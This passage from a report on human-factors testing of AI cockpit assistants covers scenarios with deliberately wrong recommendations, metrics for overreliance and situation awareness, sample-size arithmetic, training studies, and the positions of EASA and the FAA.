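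The scenarios should include cases where the assistant is right, plainly wrong, and wrong for a reason that its data don't show. For the diversion, a set might look like this:

| Scenario | What the assistant recommends | What the team learns |
|---|---|---|
| Right | The long runway, with the crosswind well inside the limit | How much time the assistant saves |
| Right but unwelcome | An unfamiliar airport, ten minutes closer for a sick passenger | Whether crews reject good advice |
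| Plainly wrong | A runway shorter than the stopping distance beside it | Whether crews check what is on the screen |
| Wrong for a hidden reason | An airport that a controller has just closed by radio | Whether crews use what they know from elsewhere |

A careful person must be able to discover the hidden reason, for example by remembering a radio call or asking the right question. Otherwise the result depends on luck. A few experienced pilots who won't take part in the test can work through each scenario beforehand, with plenty of time and no assistant. If they disagree about the best airport, it would be unfair to score one choice as a mistake. A rehearsal can also reveal a scenario that won't work as intended, like the medical emergency in the diversion experiment.

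If four in ten recommendations in a test are wrong, people will soon become more suspicious than they would be in real use, where the assistant is usually right. Testers can reduce this effect by placing the hidden problem after several correct recommendations and analysing each person's first encounter with it separately from later ones. It is also worth including a scenario in which the assistant fails halfway through a decision, to see whether the crew can carry on without it.

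A pilot may avoid a crowded airport only because another one is closer, so the team needs a record of the pilot's reasoning as well as the result. Pilots who work alone can think aloud, though this may slow them down or make them more careful than usual. Pairs don't need to, because they already talk to each other. After each scenario, before revealing whether the choice was right, the experimenter can ask which facts were decisive and what would have changed the choice.

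### Measuring reliance

Users' overall rate of agreement with a machine can look like healthy scepticism even when they accept many of its wrong recommendations. Suppose users see 100 recommendations, of which 60 are correct and 40 are wrong. They accept 54 of the correct ones and 16 of the wrong ones, so they agree with the machine 70% of the time. They have accepted 40% of the wrong recommendations (16/40) and rejected 10% of the correct ones (6/60).

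Two other groups could have the same overall agreement and behave very differently:

| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendations accepted | 54 of 60 | 60 of 60 | 42 of 60 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 16 of 40 | 10 of 40 | 28 of 40 |
| Overall agreement | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Underreliance | 10% | 0% | 30% |
| Overreliance | 40% | 25% | 70% |
| Right decisions, if rejecting a wrong recommendation always leads to a right one | 78% | 90% | 54% |

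Group C accepts correct and wrong recommendations at the same rate, so it is no better than chance at telling them apart. A team that reports only how often each group agrees with the AI can't distinguish Group C from Group B.

Even the 40% figure for Group A may overstate the effect of the AI's recommendation. If people in the version without a recommendation choose the same wrong option in six of the 40 cases, the recommendation probably accounts for about ten of the 16 mistakes. The figure is also imprecise. If all 40 cases were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 26% to 55%, and it would be wider if a few people made most of the mistakes.

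Trust questionnaires can help explain these figures but can't replace them. Asking people how often they think the assistant was right is more useful. If they guess 85 cases out of 100 and the true number is 60, the team can look for what in the display led them to overestimate it.

### Measuring awareness, workload and time

Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) compares what people know with what is happening in a simulation. The experimenter pauses the simulation without warning, blanks the displays, and asks a few questions before resuming. The simulator records the true answers, so nobody has to judge how aware a person seemed. The questions should cover all three levels of awareness. For example, the experimenter might ask a pilot how much fuel is left, which airport has a crosswind close to the limit, and which airports will still be within reach in ten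 minutes.

Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues (2025), in *Model Cards for AI Teammates*, used the technique in a reconnaissance game in which a person and a software agent each controlled an aircraft. They paused each four-minute round three times, and each player answered 48 questions over four rounds. Some of the questions were about where the two aircraft were and how much damage each had taken, which tests perception more than understanding or foresight. The pauses also came at every full minute, so players could have learned to prepare for them.

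SAGAT questions can give away the hidden problem in a scenario. If the experimenter pauses the simulation to ask how busy Hanover is, every pilot will start thinking about traffic. The experimenter can save that question until the pilot has chosen an airport, or put the pauses in other scenarios.

When a trial is too short to interrupt, people can rate their own awareness afterwards. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) had 18 people watch a self-driving car or a drone for about ten seconds before other vehicles converged on it. The participants then rated their awareness with the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), which covers how much attention the situation demanded, how much they had available, and how well they understood what was going on.

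A weakness of self-ratings is that a pilot who has never thought about traffic won't mark himself down for it. Wang and colleagues cite a direct comparison in which SAGAT measured how accurate people's knowledge was, while SART was more closely related to their confidence. In their own experiment, people rated their awareness higher when a vest vibrated to show where a hazard was than when they had only screens, which may mean that they knew more or only that they felt more confident.

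The usual SART score adds understanding to available attention and subtracts demand, so a low total can have different causes. People scored lower overall with the drone than with the car because watching the drone demanded more attention and they understood the situation less well, not because they had less attention available. A designer could simplify the display, but telling people to concentrate harder would probably help little.

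The NASA Task Load Index, the standard workload questionnaire, has separate ratings for mental, physical and time demands, effort, frustration, and how well people think they did. It overlaps with SART's ratings of attention, so the two aren't independent evidence. A small extra task, such as acknowledging a light on the panel, is a useful check on these ratings. A pilot who takes much longer than usual to respond probably has little attention to spare, whatever ratings she gives afterwards.

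Testers should measure decision time from the start of the emergency, not from when the pilot first opens the assistant, until the crew commit to an airport. How often the crew decide in time matters more than their average time. Suppose they have 90 seconds. If they average 60 seconds with one version of the assistant but overrun in 15% of cases, that version is worse than one with which they average 70 seconds and overrun in 3%.

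### How many people a test needs

Suppose a team wants to know whether a new display cuts the rate of a serious mistake from 75% to 50%. It wants an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large, using a two-sided test with a 5% threshold. With a normal approximation, the number of people in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.75 × 0.25 + 0.50 × 0.50) / (0.75 − 0.50)² ≈ 55

The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The second bracket measures how much the results would vary by chance, and the denominator is the square of the difference the team wants to detect. Detecting a drop half as large, to a mistake rate of 62.5%, would require about 212 people in each group.

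Few studies of experts are close to this size. With eight people in each group, as in the diversion experiment, Fisher's exact test would have less than a one-in-ten chance of detecting a drop from 75% to 50%.

Testers can get more data from each person by using several scenarios. If everyone sees five wrong recommendations, and each person's answers have a correlation of 0.3, five answers from one person give about as much information as 2.3 answers from different people. Each group then needs about 25 people instead of 55. But this works only for mistakes people can make repeatedly, and a pilot who has been surprised by traffic once will look for it next time.

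Small tests are much better at finding problems than at comparing designs. If a flaw in the display would mislead a quarter of pilots, there is a 90% chance that it will mislead at least one of eight. A team with only eight pilots can use them to find and fix such flaws, but should not claim that one version is safer than another. Even if 32 pilots all handle a hidden problem correctly, the true failure rate could still be as high as 9%.

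### Teaching people about the AI first

Before the test, participants need the training that real users will have, because a crew who have never seen the assistant will make mistakes that a trained crew wouldn't. Bowers and colleagues compared ways of providing this training in their reconnaissance game. They divided 60 people from a university, nearly all of them regular video-game players, into three groups of 20. One group read a six-page document covering the agent's decision-making, strengths and weaknesses. Another practised with the agent for one round. The control group learned only the commands and that the agent would help with the search.

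Each team had to find targets on a map and identify the weapons of any that were hostile. An aircraft had to fly within a weapon's range to identify it, and the agent's aircraft could withstand more damage than the player's. A sensible strategy was therefore to have the agent identify the weapons while the player's aircraft stayed at a safe distance.

Both groups that had learned about the agent gave it the dangerous work more often than the control group (p = 0.021). The difference was largest in the first two rounds. The control group then began to discover the strategy for itself. People who had read the document adopted the strategy fastest, though eight of the 20 said they needed a round or two before they could use what they had read. Most players found the agent's exact decision formulas too complex to use during the game.

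The document also made people cautious. Many of its readers left all the weapons to the agent, which usually earned them about 1,300 points. A team had to finish early to score much higher, and the agent couldn't identify every weapon in time by itself. Players who had practised were more willing to experiment, particularly with the mode in which the agent set its own priorities. Some people in the other groups avoided that mode because they didn't understand it and didn't want to learn how it worked during a scored round.

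Neither kind of training made much difference to the average score, which was 1,287 points for the readers, 1,295 for those who had practised and 1,275 for the control group. The readers' scores varied less than the scores of those who had practised (standard deviations of 140 and 253), but even this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.18).

Bowers and colleagues treat the caution as a drawback, but a commander on a real reconnaissance mission might well prefer a steady result and an unharmed crew. The game also encouraged players to take risks, because the top 20% received a bonus.

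They also report that people who had practised had a weaker grasp of how the agent worked. This comes mainly from interviews, in which these players tended to describe what the agent did instead of why. On a three-question quiz about what the agent would do next, the players who had practised averaged 1.84, the readers 1.85 and the control group 1.50, but the differences were not significant. So practice may teach people to predict an agent about as well as a document does, at least in familiar situations. Knowing why the agent behaves as it does could matter more when conditions change, which the quiz didn't test.

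People who had practised also reported more effort and frustration, although overall workload scores did not differ significantly. Bowers and colleagues recommend combining a document, structured practice and time to explore. Practice with an assistant that gives advice should include wrong advice, because players had no chance to learn to recognise it in the game.

### How European regulators classify AI

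A test plan also has to satisfy whoever approves the equipment. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, EASA, sorts AI systems by how much authority the user keeps. In guidance from March 2024, EASA describes six levels, which match the three kinds of help roughly as follows:

| Level | What the AI system does | User's authority | Kind of help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A, augmentation | Gathers or analyses information | Full | Context |
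| 1B, assistance | Supports the choice between options | Full | Recommendation, and some context |
| 2A, cooperation | Acts under the user's direction | Full | Control |
| 2B, collaboration | Decides and acts under supervision | Partial | Control |
| 3A, safeguarded automation | Decides and acts, and alerts the user when necessary | Limited | Control |
| 3B, non-supervised automation | Decides and acts with no user involved | None | Control |

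Levels 1A and 1B don't cleanly separate context from recommendations. A tool that predicts the wind on arrival belongs in 1A. A table of three airports supports a choice between them, so it could belong in 1B, along with a screen that names one airport. Applicants who are unsure have to assume the higher level. The scheme therefore might not distinguish the plain table from the recommendations in the diversion experiment, although pilots made very different choices with them. The scheme classifies tools by who has the authority to decide, but a display can influence a decision even when the pilot has that authority.

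Level 2A covers systems that carry out the user's decisions, such as one that configures the aircraft for landing on the pilot's instruction. It also covers systems that make their own decisions, provided the user can monitor and override everything they do. EASA's example of level 2B is a virtual co-pilot that shares tasks with the human pilot and discusses them in ordinary language. The FAA rejects that description in its 2024 roadmap, so regulators also disagree about whether to treat AI as a teammate or a tool.

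A system is classified at the highest level it can reach. An assistant that shows a table on 999 flights and steers the aircraft on the thousandth is a level 2 system on every flight. Under the 2024 guidance, only systems that contain machine learning receive a level. MCAS followed fixed rules, so it would have had no AI level, even though it took control from the pilots. Conventional automation raises the same questions about people, and the ordinary safety rules have to cover those questions.

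### What regulators ask for

EASA wants an AI system to be at least as safe as an equivalent traditional one. In its 2024 guidance, the agency said it would initially accept systems trained on labelled examples only below the two highest assurance levels, because it had too little operating experience to go further. Those two levels apply to software whose errors could contribute to the most serious failures.

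In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September, EASA (2026) says that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough. The paper suggests that authorities ask applicants what decision the system may influence, what it should not be used for, whether the tests cover abnormal conditions, who remains responsible, and whether the expected human role is realistic. For the diversion assistant, an applicant could answer the last question with the results of the hidden-problem scenario. If 40% of pilots accepted a wrong airport, it would be a poor answer to say that the pilot can always overrule the assistant.

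The same paper says that AI tools aviation organisations use in their own work may need no formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies their output. This is reasonable when an engineer recalculates every figure. It would be risky to apply the same exemption when someone only looks at a recommendation and approves it, because the experiments show that people often miss errors that way.

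Waller reports in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* that EASA has moved overreliance from its ethics assessment to its human-factors requirements. The ethics assessment still includes the risk that people lose their skills. An applicant could measure that risk by testing users without the software before they start using it and again some months later, as the colonoscopy studies did.

None of this is a final set of AI rules yet. In November 2025, EASA published a first proposal, NPA 2025-07, which it describes as a response to the requirements in the European Union's AI Act. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* explains that the proposal covers assistance (level 1) and teaming (level 2). Public comments closed in March 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the agency still had to respond to them in September, and that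 a second proposal will apply the general standards to particular areas of aviation.

Guidance on advanced automation is at an earlier stage. In June, EASA (2026) released a draft covering level 3 and took comments until 12 August. The draft concerns operations where the human is remote or absent altogether, which makes the handover problems described earlier harder to solve.

Developers are already building systems before the rules are final. Ryan describes FOR-DEC AI, a cockpit system from the Spanish company Kairós Aeroespacial that was one of ten finalists in a competition the agency held in September. It helps crews organise information, compare options and identify uncertainty, and the company says the pilot still makes the decisions. The system resembles the context displays that pilots liked in the diversion experiment, but being a finalist isn't evidence that it helps crews make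 better decisions.

### The position in the United States

The FAA's 2024 roadmap is a plan for developing safety assurance and does not list tests an applicant must pass. It favours starting with low-risk uses and learning from them. It also distinguishes software that stops learning before approval from software that keeps learning in service. This matters for testing because a crew's performance may not carry over once the software has changed.

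Several American announcements in 2026 concern the government's own use of AI. A July policy from the Department of Transportation (DOT, 2026) requires human oversight throughout the life of the department's AI systems but excludes AI that regulated companies use or develop. In September, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said that AI would enter the national airspace gradually and under human oversight (Ryan, 2026, *Duffy*).

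The FAA introduced one such system that month, a planning tool called SMART, in the airspace around Washington. *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace*, from FedScoop, reports that SMART combines 200 streams of data on weather, traffic and staffing to predict congestion. FAA staff are supposed to review every suggestion before anyone acts on it. SMART is meant to reduce delays, not to improve safety, so the FAA can start with a use in which a bad suggestion should usually cause delays rather than deaths.

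By November the FAA was also considering using AI for its own certification projects, according to Daleo (2026), in *Bedford*. This is separate from the question of how to certify aircraft that contain AI.

American and European rules for large aircraft (both numbered 25.1302) already require cockpit equipment to let trained crews do their tasks safely. As far as practicable, the equipment must also help crews manage the errors that designers can reasonably expect. Decades of experiments make it hard to deny that accepting a wrong recommendation is one of those errors.

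### Monitoring after introduction

Even a good test covers few people and few situations, so testing before approval can't reveal every problem. EASA's guidance therefore calls for a safety assessment during development, followed by continuous assessment based on data from the system in use. Its conference paper adds that authorities should ask how a company will detect falling performance, misuse, and changes in the data the system receives.

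An airline can first run the assistant on the ground, without showing crews its output, and compare its choices with theirs. It can then show the context to a few crews, add recommendations if the simulator results support them, and extend the system route by route. The FAA is expanding SMART in a similarly gradual way while it continues to test the tool and train staff.

Records from actual use are weak evidence about rare mistakes. Suppose an airline has 200 diversions a year and the assistant gives a wrong recommendation in 2% of them, or four. If crews accept 40% of those wrong recommendations, the airline will see one or two bad decisions a year, too few to tell whether the acceptance rate has doubled. It can learn much more by including wrong recommendations in the simulator sessions that pilots already attend.

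Where decisions are frequent, totals can show that staff are accepting wrong recommendations, even if no one knows which ones were wrong. Suppose checks show that a hospital's software is right 90% of the time, and staff accept 97% of its recommendations. Out of every 100 recommendations, ten are wrong and staff reject only three, so they accept at least seven wrong ones.

An update can also make users' experience misleading. If the old version failed in fog and the new one fails in snow, crews who learned to be careful in fog will be careful in the wrong conditions. The airline should tell them what changed and repeat at least the scenarios with wrong recommendations.

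*Developing Guidelines for Human-LLM Agent Teams* (Yurrita, Dell'Anna and colleagues, 2026) lists 24 guidelines for people who work with agents based on language models, including periodic audits and adjustment to system updates. The guidelines are based on a workshop with 15 experts and a review of 93 studies, and ten other experts judged that the guidelines could help prevent problems in workplaces. Nobody has yet shown that teams that follow them make fewer mistakes. People also have more time to correct an error by a workplace agent that orders supplies than an error by a cockpit assistant.

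Before introducing the system, the operator should decide when it would switch off the recommendations, for example if crews accept more than a set share of wrong ones in the simulator. Agreeing on a limit is much harder once the system is popular and the schedule depends on it. Crews also need regular practice with the context display alone, so that they can keep working when recommendations are unavailable.
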